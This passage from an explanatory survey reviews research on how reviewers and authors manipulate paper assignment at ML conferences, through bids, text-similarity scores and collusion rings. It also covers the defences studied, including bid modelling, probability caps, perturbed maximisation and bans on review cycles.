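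These rates depend heavily on the conference. A plain bid succeeded only 31% of the time in Xing and Brian's simulation. The 40% figure is still worrying, because an author looking for an accomplice can choose from far more unsuitable reviewers than suitable ones.

Wu and colleagues then changed how the software uses bids. Instead of feeding each bid directly into the reviewer's own score, they treated everyone's bids as training data for a statistical model. The model predicts how strongly a reviewer would bid on a paper from the match in subject area, the text score and the title. They used a form of linear regression, which chooses a list of weights w to minimise

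‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

Each row of X describes one reviewer-paper pair, y lists the actual bids as numbers from 0 to 3, and λ controls a penalty on large weights. The assignment then uses the predicted bid instead of the actual one. One person can make at most 60 positive bids, while the data cover about six million pairs, so a single bid has little effect on the weights.

Bidding only on the target paper now lowered the reviewer's chance of getting it, because the model had less evidence that the reviewer was suited to papers of that kind.

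A better-informed group could still succeed. Wu and colleagues gave their attackers complete knowledge of the system and everybody's bids, and let them choose the bids that would raise the predicted score most. The researchers excluded the 50 best candidates for each paper, who would not need to cheat. A reviewer initially ranked 51st for a paper was assigned it up to 5% of the time when acting alone and 22% in a group of ten.

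To stop such groups, the software recalculates each leading candidate's score without that person's bids and without those of the few other reviewers who raised it most. If the candidate would then fall out of the top 50, the software removes them from consideration for that paper. Organisers must decide in advance how large a group to guard against:

| Group size guarded against | Honest top-50 candidates removed | Honest top-5 candidates removed | Papers left short of reviewers |
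|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 2.2% | 0 |
| 3 | 52.8% | 6.9% | 4 |
| 5 | 65.7% | 13.9% | 24 |

The method caught nearly all successful attacks by groups no larger than the size it was set to protect against. It was weaker against larger groups. When set for groups of up to four people, it caught about 40% of the successful attacks by groups of five. These tests assumed that the attackers did not know about the removal step.

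The false alarms did little damage to the assignment, since most of the people removed would not have been assigned the paper anyway. The new scoring model made a much bigger difference. It reduced the share of assignments going to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper from 99% under the 2014 formula to 44%, but raised the average text score from 0.73 to 0.85. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much information bids add to the texts. The experiment can't settle that, because its artificial bids were based partly on texts.

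Wu and colleagues also assumed that nobody could tamper with the text scores. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) and ARR relied on the same assumption when they abolished bidding to prevent manipulation, which left them more dependent on text matching.

### Manipulating the text score

Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, tested that assumption on 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023. They used SPECTER, a widely used program that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on related topics get similar lists. A reviewer's text score for a submission depends on how close its list is to those of the reviewer's own past papers, usually the ten most recent.

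Each member of a colluding pair controls part of this comparison. Many conferences let reviewers select which past papers the software considers, and authors write their own abstracts. In the experiment, the reviewer chose past papers with the target in mind, and the author's abstract was reworded to resemble the reviewer's work more closely.

Most tests began with a reviewer ranked 101st for the target paper. OpenReview set text scores to zero for reviewers below the top 100, so such a reviewer would have been very unlikely to get the paper honestly. Hsieh and colleagues counted a test as a success if the reviewer rose into the top five, since most papers have three to six reviewers.

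| What the pair changed | Reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's selection of past papers | 41% |
| Abstract, with scores averaged over all past papers | 32% |
| Abstract, with scores based on the closest past paper | 49% |
| Both, with automatic rewording | 93% |
| Both, with rewording checked by a person | 92% |

The last row comes from only 25 pairs, but the automatic version covered 300. Reviewers who started in 1,001st place still reached the top five in 67% of 100 trials, so distance from the topic gave limited protection. The first row is perhaps the most troubling for organisers, because the reviewer needs no help from the author beyond knowing which paper to aim for, and every paper on the reviewer's list is genuine.

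Hsieh and colleagues also asked 58 people with reviewing experience to skim papers for about ten minutes each. Some of the abstracts had been manipulated, and a language model had harmlessly paraphrased the others. The readers found 24% of the manipulated abstracts inconsistent with the paper, compared with 6% of the paraphrased ones. They also called more of the manipulated abstracts incoherent, though that difference could be due to chance. None of the readers suspected cheating but, like most reviewers, they did not know to look for it. A clumsy abstract has many innocent explanations, so a complaint about one would be poor evidence of collusion.

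A high text score does not guarantee an assignment. In the manipulated example above, A had the highest score for paper 1, but the paper still went to B. Hsieh and colleagues measured only the ranking and left out reviewers' load limits and conflicts of interest, so 92% is not the share of colluders who would have been assigned the paper they wanted. They also left out bids, which could have helped the colluders further.

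Their recommendations follow from the results:

- Require reviewers to list more of their past papers.
- Average the scores over those papers, or use a high percentile such as the 75th, instead of taking the closest match.
- Warn reviewers that abstracts may have been manipulated.
- Add randomness to the assignment.
- Develop text-matching programs that small changes in wording affect less.

Requiring reviewers to list many past papers works best when combined with scoring them by average or 75th-percentile similarity instead of the closest match. Suppose a reviewer has ten past papers, one with a similarity of 0.9 to the target paper and nine with 0.5. The closest match gives a score of 0.9, the average gives 0.54, and the 75th percentile gives 0.5. If the reviewer is allowed to list just the best-matching paper, all three methods give 0.9. But a long list can misrepresent an honest researcher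 who has changed fields, and conferences generally prefer the closest match because it has seemed to find better reviewers.

Hsieh and colleagues warned the conference platform before publishing. The platform has since introduced safeguards, and at least one major AI conference has used them. The success rates therefore describe the system before those changes.

### From a captured assignment to a higher score

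Zhou and colleagues followed captured papers through to their reviews, which neither of these experiments did. They used CABAL, their simulated conference with 140 language-model reviewers based on real researchers' publication records. Of these reviewers, 92 were also authors. In one collusive version of the conference, about 20% of these authors formed rings of two or three, and in the other, about 50% did. Each collusive version had an honest counterpart with the same papers, reviewers, conflicts and assignment method.

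Reviewers could bid only on the 20 papers closest to their own work, and ring members targeted one another's papers within that list. They bid "Very High" on every target. When the same people behaved honestly, they did so for only 16–18% of those papers. The table gives averages over seven runs:

| Authors colluding | Planned pairings achieved (honest → collusive) | Targeted papers with at least one friendly reviewer (honest → collusive) |
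|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.7% → 64.1% | 29.6% → 71.8% |
| 50% | 18.3% → 62.4% | 28.0% → 76.9% |

The scoring rule made this relatively easy. It added four points for a "Very High" bid and two for a "High" one, while no text score was above 0.74. Among the papers that a reviewer could bid on, expertise therefore did little more than break ties. AAAI's formula gives expertise more weight, so these rates should not be applied to AAAI.

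The gap of about two points between friendly and honest reviewers' scores is partly a result of the instructions. Zhou and colleagues told some colluders to give the highest score above 6 that they could defend, and told the others to give the highest score that a fair expert could plausibly give. The second group is more informative. Its scores averaged 6.5 and 6.3 in the two versions, about a point and a half above honest reviewers' scores. If human reviewers have similar latitude, a colluder can help a friend substantially without writing anything indefensible.

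Captured papers gained 0.84 to 0.89 points in their average over three reviews. Targeted papers that no friend managed to review hardly changed. Across the whole conference, the effects were smaller:

| Measure | Honest | 20% colluding | 50% colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average review score | 4.34 | 4.47 | 4.72 |
| Reviews scoring above 5.5 | 28.2% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| Correlation with an independent grader's scores | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

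If a conference accepts a fixed share of papers, this inflation makes acceptance harder for authors outside the rings. The independent grader was also a language model and was given only titles and abstracts, so its scores are at best a rough guide to quality.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether software could find the rings from bids and authorship alone, using one honest and two collusive versions of the conference. One method looks for reviewers who refuse most papers and want only a few. It rated the colluders less suspicious than when they were honest, because they had kept their ordinary bids and added enthusiastic ones. Another method looks for pairs who bid on each other's papers. It ranked the colluders fairly high for suspicion, but ranked the same people almost as high when they were honest, because they worked on similar topics.

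Other methods look for whole groups. The densest-group method finds the set of reviewers with the most bids on one another's work. TellTail looks for groups whose members bid on one another's work more than their general activity would explain, and Fraudar looks for reviewers who concentrate on the same less popular papers. Some of TellTail's figures are fractions because they are averages over repeated searches.

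| Method | Bids used | Colluders found / people flagged (18 colluders) | Colluders found / people flagged (47 colluders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densest group | High and Very High | 16 / 89 | 42 / 77 |
| Fraudar | High and Very High | 15 / 97 | 41 / 101 |
| TellTail | High and Very High | 2.0 / 15.0 | 12.3 / 16.7 |
| Fraudar | Very High only | 6 / 36 | 9 / 21 |
| TellTail | Very High only | 3.2 / 4.2 | 5.9 / 7.4 |

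The densest-group method found 16 of the 18 colluders only by flagging 89 of the 140 reviewers. In the honest version it flagged 17 of the same 18 people, so it was mostly detecting a shared research area. TellTail was much more precise when it used only the strongest bids, and its flagged sets included at least one complete ring, but it missed more than four-fifths of the colluders. Zhou and colleagues knew that their colluders always made the strongest possible bid. A real ring could bid "High" instead and not appear in data limited to the strongest bids, though it would then get fewer of its papers.

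### Other inputs that reviewers control

All three studies measure what a person could achieve by trying to cheat, but not how many people try. Wu and colleagues invented the bids, Hsieh and colleagues created the colluding pairs, and Zhou and colleagues simulated the entire conference. Experiments with human bidders have the same limit. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2022) records bids from a mock conference where participants bid once honestly and once maliciously, but they cheated because the researchers had asked them to.

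Even so, the studies support the general conclusion that reviewers can steer their assignments through any information they supply about themselves, if the software uses it. Abolishing bids removes one such input but leaves the reviewer's list of past papers. Subject areas are another input, since reviewers often choose their own. Declared conflicts of interest are probably another, although none of these studies tested them. In the three-by-three example, declaring a false conflict with paper 2 would have given B the same result as refusing it.

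OpenReview found 94 false profiles, which is evidence that people falsify such information. Shah and colleagues explain that an impostor can also tailor the false profile to fit the target paper. They add that many conferences automatically import the previous year's reviewers, so an undetected impostor may be invited back.

They recommend checking that a reviewer's past papers came from the same account or email address as the reviews. This would make it harder to claim someone else's papers, but researchers could still list only those of their own papers that are likely to get them assigned a friend's submission.

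## How does randomised assignment limit manipulation, and what does it cost?

Organisers who randomise assignment accept that any score may be false and limit what a reviewer can gain from a high one, whereas Wu and colleagues tried to make bids harder to manipulate and Hsieh and colleagues looked for ways to protect the text scores. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed capping the probability that any one reviewer is assigned any one paper. With a cap of 0.5, a reviewer who falsifies bids, subject areas and past papers all at once still fails to get the paper they want at least half the time.

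The cap also protects against "torpedo reviewing", in which someone tries to get a rival's paper in order to reject it. A third use is to let conferences publish their scores and software with less risk of exposing reviewers. Standard assignment is predictable, so publishing both would reveal who reviewed what. Under a cap of 0.5, nobody could use them to identify a reviewer with more than 50% certainty.

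### From yes-or-no to probabilities

In the standard method, x(p,r) is 1 if reviewer r gets paper p and 0 if not. Jecmen and colleagues let x(p,r) take any value from 0 to 1 and treat it as the probability that r gets p. The program still maximises the sum of x(p,r) · S(p,r), and the earlier conditions still hold, so each paper's probabilities add up to the number of reviewers it needs. The only new condition is that no probability may exceed the cap, Q.

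The sum is now the expected assignment quality, or the average over many draws. The problem is still a linear program, so a conference can solve it with the software it already has.

Here is one solution for the earlier example of three papers and three reviewers, with a cap of 0.5:

| Reviewer | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

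Under standard assignment, B could guarantee getting paper 1 by refusing paper 2. With randomised assignment, B has a 50% chance of getting paper 1 whether or not B refuses paper 2. Randomising also lowers expected quality by 16%, from 2.2 to 1.85. This loss is unusually large because there are so few reviewers, and some papers must go to people poorly suited to review them.

With a cap of Q, a paper that needs three reviewers must also have at least 3/Q candidates, which is six for a cap of 0.5 and 30 for a cap of 0.1. One small conference in the experiments had only 24 reviewers, so it could not use a cap of 0.1.

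### Drawing the assignment

Organisers have to draw a complete assignment at once, in a way that gives each pair the right probability of appearing. If they tossed a separate coin for each pair, paper 1 might get both A and B, or neither. In the example, one coin toss for the whole assignment is enough. Heads gives paper 1 to A, paper 2 to C and paper 3 to B, and tails gives paper 1 to B, paper 2 to A and paper 3 to C.

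An extension of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such a draw exists for every table of probabilities that meets the conditions. Jecmen and colleagues give a procedure for carrying it out, which also shows why it is always possible:

1. Start from any pair whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The paper's total is a whole number, so at least one other reviewer must also have such a probability for that paper. Move to that reviewer.
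2. If the reviewer has another undecided paper, move on to it. If not, the reviewer's total is not a whole number. All the reviewers' totals add up to a whole number, so some other reviewer must also have a fractional total, and the trail continues from there.
3. The trail can always continue, but there are only so many papers and reviewers. Sooner or later it returns to a point it has already visited and forms a loop.
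4. Go around the loop, raising and lowering probabilities by the same amount so that each paper's total stays the same. Stop when a probability reaches 0 or 1, or a reviewer's total reaches 0 or the load limit.
5. Repeat until every probability is 0 or 1.

The changes in step 4 can go in either direction around the loop. If the largest possible change is α in one direction and β in the other, the procedure picks the first direction with probability β/(α + β) and the second with probability α/(α + β). A probability that rises by α in the first case and falls by β in the second therefore changes on average by αβ/(α + β) − βα/(α + β) = 0. Since no round changes a pair's probability on average, each pair's chance of ending at 1 equals its original probability.

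For example, suppose one reviewer has a 0.7 chance of getting a paper and another has a 0.3 chance. The first reviewer's probability can rise by 0.3 to 1 or fall by 0.7 to 0. The procedure raises it with probability 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.7, so the first reviewer gets the paper 70% of the time.

### The test on ICLR data

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on text scores recreated from ICLR 2018, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. Each paper needed three reviewers, and each reviewer could take at most six papers. Solving the program and drawing an assignment took 41 seconds on average on an eight-core computer.

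The data contained no bids, so the researchers simulated them. A fifth of the honest reviewers did not bid, half bid on a few papers close to their own work, and the rest bid on more papers. One malicious reviewer bid positively on a target paper and negatively on every other paper. The researchers repeated this with 50 randomly chosen targets and varied how well the malicious reviewer's earlier work matched the target.

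Under standard assignment, reviewers who did not bid had little chance of getting the target paper unless they were among its four best matches. The eighth-ranked reviewer never got it without bidding but always got it by manipulating their bids. Even the 100th-ranked reviewer got it more than a quarter of the time by manipulating their bids. Randomised assignment with a cap of 0.5 limited every reviewer's chance to at most 50%.

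The cap slightly increased the chance of success for some reviewers from distant fields, because the program has to draw on more candidates for each paper. Their chances remained below 50%, and organisers may more easily notice a keen bid from someone in the wrong field.

With this cap, the assignment kept 90.8% of the highest possible quality.

A colluder should expect to reach the cap, because the best strategy is obviously to bid as high as possible on the target and as low as possible on everything else. Colluders can also try again at later conferences, and a 50% chance at each one gives a 75% chance of succeeding at least once over two conferences and 87.5% over three. But repeated failures make it harder for colluders to tell an unlucky partner from a cheat, as Xing and Brian showed.

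### Groups and duplicate accounts

Because the cap applies to each reviewer separately, a group of colluders can still fill most of the places on a paper. Suppose a paper needs three reviewers and five of the eligible reviewers are colluding with its author. If their manipulated scores raise all five assignment probabilities to a cap of 0.5, the expected number of colluders on the paper is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which leaves an average of half a place for honest reviewers.

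The colluders will usually have a majority. If p is the probability that at most one of them gets the paper, the expected number of colluders assigned to it is at most 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p. For this to reach 2.5, p can be at most 0.25, so at least two colluders get the paper at least 75% of the time. A sixth colluder would let the group take all three places every time. Without a cap, three colluders could do that, so a cap of 0.5 doubles the number of people needed to control a paper completely.

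Even two colluders can do better than the cap suggests, because the procedure guarantees only each reviewer's own probability of getting the paper. If the two are next to each other on the same loop, one's probability rises as the other's falls, and exactly one of them may get the paper every time. If the draws were independent, at least one would get it 75% of the time.

Duplicate accounts create the same problem with fewer people. The software caps each account separately, so one person with two accounts can expect up to one review of the target paper instead of half a review, and six accounts could take all three places. A probability cap is therefore only as effective as the conference's identity checks, which can fail, as OpenReview's 94 false profiles show.

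Organisers might respond by capping the probability that two particular reviewers both get a paper. Jecmen and colleagues proved that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits of this kind is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The problem becomes manageable if organisers divide reviewers into separate groups, such as institutions, and allow at most one member of each group on a paper. This takes two changes:

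- The linear program gets an extra condition: for each paper, the probabilities of a group's members add up to no more than 1.
- In the draw, a trail that reaches a paper from one member of a group leaves through another member where possible, so that one gains what the other loses. Where this is impossible, the procedure stops before the group's total passes the next whole number. A group whose total starts at 1 or less can then never end up with two members on the paper.

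This rule would cut the expected number of colluders on the paper from 2.5 to at most 1 if all five came from one institution, but it would have no effect if they came from five different ones. People who recruit strangers online can easily choose partners at other institutions.

The rule barely reduced assignment quality in the experiments. With a cap of 0.5 and groups of 15 reviewers, it caused no loss beyond that from the cap. With three groups of 811, the assignment kept 99.1% of the quality it had with the cap alone. But the data did not include reviewers' institutions, so the researchers formed the groups at random. Real colleagues often work on the same topics, which could make the loss larger.

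Co-authorship does not divide people into separate groups. A may have written papers with B, and B with C, though A and C have never met. Cui and colleagues take two steps that make past co-authors less likely to review the same paper, but do not rule it out. Their program subtracts a penalty from the total when past co-authors have a high combined probability of getting the same paper. They also change the draw so that, at each paper, the trail goes to a past co-author of the previous reviewer if possible, and otherwise to someone from the same region. On a simulated conference with 20,000 papers, adding the new draw to the penalty reduced the number of co-author pairs reviewing the same paper from 199 to 26, without reducing assignment quality.

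### Spreading the probability further

A cap restricts the highest probabilities, but the program scores many ways of setting the others equally. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a conference that covers two subjects. One subject has three papers and three reviewers, and the other has two of each. Every paper needs one reviewer, every reviewer takes one paper, and the similarity score is 1 within a subject and 0 across subjects.

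In the larger subject, each reviewer could have a one-third chance of getting each paper without any loss of quality. The smaller subject has only two reviewers, so it needs a cap of at least 0.5. If that cap applies to the whole conference, the program scores probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the larger subject the same as an even split, and common software tends to return the uneven version. A colluder then has a 50% chance instead of 33%, and no paper gets a better reviewer.

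The original method lets organisers set a different cap for each pair. According to Xu and colleagues, conferences have used only a single cap, because choosing so many values by hand would be a lot of work.

Their alternative, perturbed maximisation, keeps the cap but replaces x(p,r) in the sum with f(x(p,r)), where f rises more slowly as x grows. The first few percentage points of a reviewer's probability then add more to the total than the last few. According to Cui and colleagues, NeurIPS used f(x) = x − 0.1x² in 2024 and 2025. With this function and a similarity score of 1, two reviewers at 0.5 contribute 2 × (0.5 − 0.025) = 0.95, while three reviewers at one-third contribute about 0.967, so maximising the sum favours the three-way split.

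The function also determines how much quality the program will give up for extra randomness. If a reviewer with score S already has probability x of being assigned a paper, raising that probability slightly adds value at a rate of S(1 − 0.2x). For a reviewer with a score of 1 and a probability of 0.5, the rate is 0.9. If load limits do not interfere, another reviewer with a score of 0.95 will get some of the probability, but one with a score of 0.7 will not. The method mostly spreads papers among reviewers who suit them about equally well.

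Xu and colleagues proved that in conferences made up of distinct subjects, like the one in their example, the method does at least as well as the cap alone on quality and on every measure of randomness they considered. The proof requires enough reviewers in each subject and a gentle enough curve. For NeurIPS's function, it requires scores within a subject to be more than 1.25 times those across subjects.

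In tests on real data, perturbed maximisation spread the probabilities more widely than the cap alone at the same quality. The highest probability did not rise on bids from a 2015 conference on autonomous agents, but it rose by 0.02 on the ICLR data, an increase the researchers had chosen to allow.

Cui and colleagues compared the two methods with a cap of 0.9. Each paper needed four reviewers. The table shows the share of the highest possible quality that each method kept and the average number of reviewers who had some chance of getting a paper:

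| Conference data | Quality, cap alone | Quality, perturbed | Possible reviewers, cap alone | Possible reviewers, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 simulated papers | 99.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 39 |
| 2,446 published papers, simulated bids | 99.7% | 97.8% | 5 | 20 |
| ICLR 2018, 911 papers | 99.5% | 98.8% | 5 | 14 |

These losses are small partly because the cap is loose. A colluder can still have up to a 90% chance of getting the target paper, and many of the extra reviewers may have only a tiny chance. In Xu and colleagues' ICLR test, the version that kept 95% of the quality gave each paper's most likely reviewer an 87% chance on average. Strong protection requires a much lower cap, which reduces quality further.

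### How the cap compares with other defences

In their 2022 paper on trade-offs, Jecmen and colleagues compared the probability cap with six other ways of limiting bid manipulation. They asked whether each one:

- produces good matches;
- lets reviewers express unusual preferences;
- gives them a reason to bid;
- keeps attackers' success rates low;
- makes an attack difficult to plan;
- is easy to adjust;
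- can handle a large conference.

None met all seven criteria. The ratings are mostly reasoned judgments, since the methods assume different kinds of attacker and a direct comparison would be hard to set up. Apart from bans on reciprocal reviewing, the alternatives were:

| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of bids | Reviewers must bid positively on several papers | A colluder can add bids on papers far outside their field, which they are unlikely to get |
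| Random display | Each reviewer can bid only on a random selection of papers | Strong protection means hiding many papers from honest reviewers |
| Geographic diversity | Reviewers of a paper must come from different regions, or one must come from outside the authors' region | It does not stop people acting alone or groups that span regions |
| Bid modelling | A statistical model replaces each bid with a prediction based on everyone's bids | Reviewers find it hard to correct a wrong text score |
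| Reviewer clustering | Software forms groups of similar reviewers, gives papers to groups by their average bids, and distributes them at random within each group | Reviewers can leave the bidding to the rest of their group |

Random display can offer the same guarantee as a cap on assignment probabilities. If reviewers see a random half of the papers and can be assigned only those, nobody has more than a 50% chance of getting any particular paper. But a cap of 0.5 always gives at least as high an expected quality, as long as reviewers would bid the same way under both systems. Averaging the best assignments over every possible display gives each reviewer-paper pair a probability of at most 0.5, because a reviewer can get a paper only when it is displayed. The capped program could choose this average, and it picks the option with the highest expected quality. Random display does save reviewers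 from spending time on bids that the capped system's random draw would later ignore.

Bid modelling, the method of Wu and colleagues, weakens the incentive to bid. Jecmen and colleagues compared the papers that each of 1,000 simulated reviewers would get with honest bids and with no bids, and counted the papers that appeared on only one of the two lists. The average was 1.4 papers under bid modelling and 3.0 under a standard method. Most reviewers under bid modelling got exactly the same papers either way, so an honest reviewer might reasonably decide not to bid.

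The choice between bid modelling and a cap depends on which information organisers trust. Bid modelling can be very effective if the text scores and subject areas are genuine. A cap uses all the scores as given, so it cannot benefit if some are more reliable, but its guarantee for each account holds even if every input is false. Hsieh and colleagues later managed to manipulate text scores, which strengthens the case for the cap.

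Organisers can also combine defences. AAAI used a minimum number of bids, a geographic rule and a cap together in 2022. Its 2026 system added randomness through a version of perturbed maximisation.

### Do papers get worse reviewers?

Randomisation takes some papers away from the reviewers with the highest similarity scores. On the ICLR data, capping the probability of each reviewer-paper assignment at 0.5 reduced total similarity by 9.2%. But similarity scores only predict how good a review will be, and authors care whether their reviewers actually know less.

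Randomised assignment itself provides a way to find out. Because the organisers know each pair's probability, they can use the reviews they received to estimate what a different assignment policy would have produced. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, do this by giving each review a weight:

weight = probability of the pair under the other policy ÷ probability under the policy in use

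Suppose reviewers A and B each had a 50% chance of getting a paper that standard assignment would always have given to A. To estimate the results of standard assignment, the organisers give A's review a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 if the draw picks A, and B's review a weight of 0 if it picks B. A is picked half the time, so A's review has an average weight of 1, the same as under standard assignment. The organisers can learn very little from one paper, but the errors tend to average out over many papers.

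The method can't estimate reviews for reviewer-paper pairs that the other policy would have used but that had no chance of being assigned, because there is nothing to reweight. Saveski and colleagues therefore calculated ranges for the missing values under several assumptions. The most cautious range allows any answer on the rating scale. A narrower one assumes that if one pair matches at least as well as another on every component, such as bids and text, its reviewer will have at least as much expertise. This held in 76% to 80% of the possible comparisons between observed pairs. Another range assumes that pairs with similar scores have similar expertise.

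They applied the method to two events that had used a probability cap. One was a 2021 workshop on data privacy, with 95 papers, 35 reviewers and a cap of 0.5. The other was AAAI 2022, where they studied the assignment of one senior reviewer to each of 8,450 papers, from a pool of 3,145, with a cap of 0.52. Reviewers had rated their own expertise on each paper.

At the workshop, estimated expertise would have been about the same without randomisation. At AAAI, caps of 0.6 or more would have produced only slightly higher expertise than caps between 0.4 and 0.6. The loss in expertise was therefore much less serious than you would expect from the loss in similarity scores, probably because small differences in similarity between good candidates are a poor guide to who knows more.

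This is the best available answer to the objection because it uses reviews from real events. However, it relies on reviewers' opinions of their own expertise, and an expert can still write a careless review. Confidence ratings gave similar results but have the same weakness.

When reviewers manipulate their bids, the usual comparison also makes standard assignment look better than it is. B's false refusal of paper 2, for example, lowered the true quality but not the measured quality. Some of the quality that a conference appears to lose by randomising may therefore have existed only in false scores.

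Organisers can also use the same method to decide how much to rely on bids, which matters because bids are easy to manipulate. At the workshop, where bids and text scores had equal weight, raising the text weight to between 0.75 and 0.9 would have increased expertise. At AAAI, giving more weight to positive bids might have increased it slightly. Because these results differ, they do not support a general rule for or against bids.

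Averages can also hide losses for individual papers. Suppose a paper needs three reviewers and only three people at the conference understand its topic well. Standard assignment can give it all three. With a cap of 0.5, it gets 1.5 of them on average, and outsiders write the other reviews. A few dozen papers like this would barely change an average over thousands.

Jecmen and colleagues' 2020 paper includes a version of the method that maximises the expected score of the worst-served paper instead of the total score, which helps spread the losses. Organisers could also raise the cap for papers with few suitable reviewers, but those papers tend to come from small fields, where authors and reviewers are most likely to know one another.

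## Can assignment rules stop reciprocal reviewing?

A probability cap limits a reviewer's chance of getting a paper, regardless of who wrote it. But organisers know who wrote each paper, so they can add rules that prevent two authors from reviewing each other's work, or make it less likely. AAAI has tried several such rules since 2021.

### How review cycles arise

*Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2021) defines a review cycle as a group of reviewers in which each reviews a paper by the next, and the last reviews a paper by the first. A cycle's length is the number of reviewers in it, so a cycle of length one is an author reviewing their own paper.

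Short cycles suit colluders best. In a 2-cycle, two people can return each other's favours within the same conference without having to trust anyone else. In a 3-cycle, each member helps someone who can't help them back directly, so the deal also depends on a third person.

Cycles also form without dishonesty, because if one author's research makes them a good reviewer for another's paper, the reverse is probably true. Suppose that, in the earlier example with three papers and three reviewers, A wrote paper 2, B wrote paper 1 and an outsider wrote paper 3. The best assignment gives paper 1 to A and paper 2 to B, so A and B review each other. To avoid this, the organisers would have to give paper 2 to C and paper 3 to B, and the total score would fall from 2.2 to 1.7.

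Boehmer and colleagues measured how often this happens, using the ICLR 2018 submissions. Because ICLR does not reveal who its reviewers are, they treated the authors as the reviewers. They drew samples with half as many reviewers as papers. Each paper needed three reviews and nobody could take more than six papers, so everyone had a full load. The data included no bids that anyone could have manipulated. Even so, in samples of 900 papers, many reviewers and papers in the highest-scoring assignment belonged to short cycles:

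| Cycle length | Reviewers in a cycle | Papers in a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 15% |
| 2 or 3 | 41% | 20% |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 55% | 27% |

Real conferences probably have lower rates, because some of their reviewers have not submitted a paper. When Boehmer and colleagues added more authors to the reviewer pool, a smaller share of reviewers belonged to cycles but a larger share of papers did, because more papers had an author in the pool. Requiring authors to review, as ICML does, may therefore relieve the shortage of reviewers but create more opportunities for reciprocal deals.

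### Finding an assignment without short cycles

The ordinary assignment problem is easy for a computer, but Boehmer and colleagues proved that banning 2-cycles makes it NP-hard. It remains NP-hard even if each paper needs only one review and has at most two authors and three possible reviewers, and nobody writes more than two papers.

Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a conference. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z" and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. In the imaginary conference:

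- for each variable, the choice of who reviews certain papers represents setting it to true or false;
- for each condition, at least one of three reviewers has to take a paper that represents one part of the condition, such as "not z";
- taking that paper completes a 2-cycle if that part of the condition is false.

An assignment without 2-cycles therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding such assignments would also solve the puzzle quickly, which no known method does in every case.

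These hard cases don't look much like real conferences. They arise only when reviewers have a great many conflicts of interest, or when papers have many authors and authors have many papers.

At a large conference without such extremes, a simple method always works. Suppose that no paper has more than ten authors and nobody reviews more than six papers. If a paper still needs a reviewer, its authors are reviewing at most 60 papers, which at most 600 people wrote. Only these 600 people would create a 2-cycle by reviewing the paper. If thousands of others have no conflict of interest, many candidates remain. When they all have a full load, the method moves one of them over from another paper and gives that paper to someone who can take on another review.

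Boehmer and colleagues worked out how large a conference must be for this to succeed every time. For three reviews per paper, six papers per reviewer and at least as many reviewers as papers, an assignment without cycles of length z or less always exists if

n ≥ 6 + 1.5c + (3m)^z + 2(6m)^z

Here n is the number of papers, c is the largest number of papers with which any reviewer has a conflict, and m is the upper limit on both authors per paper and papers per author. AAAI had 9,251 submissions in 2022 and let nobody submit more than ten. If no paper had more than ten authors and no reviewer had more than 700 conflicts, the formula requires 9,156 papers to rule out 2-cycles, so AAAI had just enough. Ruling out 3-cycles as well would require about 460,000 papers.

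This guarantee covers only conflicts of interest, and a reviewer without a conflict may know nothing about the subject. Boehmer and colleagues' method therefore adds the highest-scoring available reviewer-paper pair at each step, unless that pair would complete a short cycle. It found an assignment in every test on the ICLR data, including many that were too small for the guarantee. On average, it lost about 3.1% of the highest possible quality when it ruled out 2-cycles, and 3.3% when it ruled out all cycles of up to four. An exact method lost at most 0.8% on average for 2-cycles, but when it also had to exclude 3-cycles, it ran out of memory on samples of more than 225 papers. The step-by-step method never took more than 30 seconds.

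### Longer rings and delayed favours

A ban on cycles of up to k reviewers does not stop a ring of k + 1. If a conference bans only 2-cycles, A can review B's paper, B can review C's and C can review A's. In Boehmer and colleagues' tests, assignments without 2-cycles still contained 3-cycles, though considerably fewer than standard assignments. The most elaborate strategy in Xing and Brian's simulation used a ring of this kind.

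Banning cycles of up to four did hardly more harm than banning 2-cycles, so organisers could reasonably ban the longer ones too. But they can't always ban cycles of every length. If every reviewer has also submitted a paper, we can go from any paper to one of its reviewers, then to a paper by that reviewer, and so on without getting stuck. Because the number of papers is finite, we must eventually return to a paper we have already visited, which completes a cycle.

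Colluders also don't need a cycle, because they can take turns helping each other at different conferences, as in Xing and Brian's model of repeated deals.

### AAAI's first system

AAAI's 2021 organisers checked the information that people supplied before they assigned any papers. Leyton-Brown and colleagues describe three kinds of check.

The organisers also checked for false conflicts of interest, which can steer an assignment just as refusing papers can. They examined everyone who had listed at least eight email domains as affiliations, declared conflicts with at least 15 people they had never written a paper with, or declared conflicts with at least ten people who had not declared one in return. One person had listed 35 domains, and another had declared 57 conflicts that the other people had not declared. The organisers deleted declarations that people's public profiles did not justify.

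Another check dealt with lopsided bidding. The software ignored all of a reviewer's bids if fewer than nine were positive, counting each "in a pinch" as half. It also ignored a reviewer's refusals if they outnumbered "willing" and "eager" bids by more than six to one, which made it harder to get one paper by refusing all the others.

The remaining check looked for collusion rings, and counted only "willing" and "eager" bids as positive. The software discarded all of a reviewer's bids in either of these cases:
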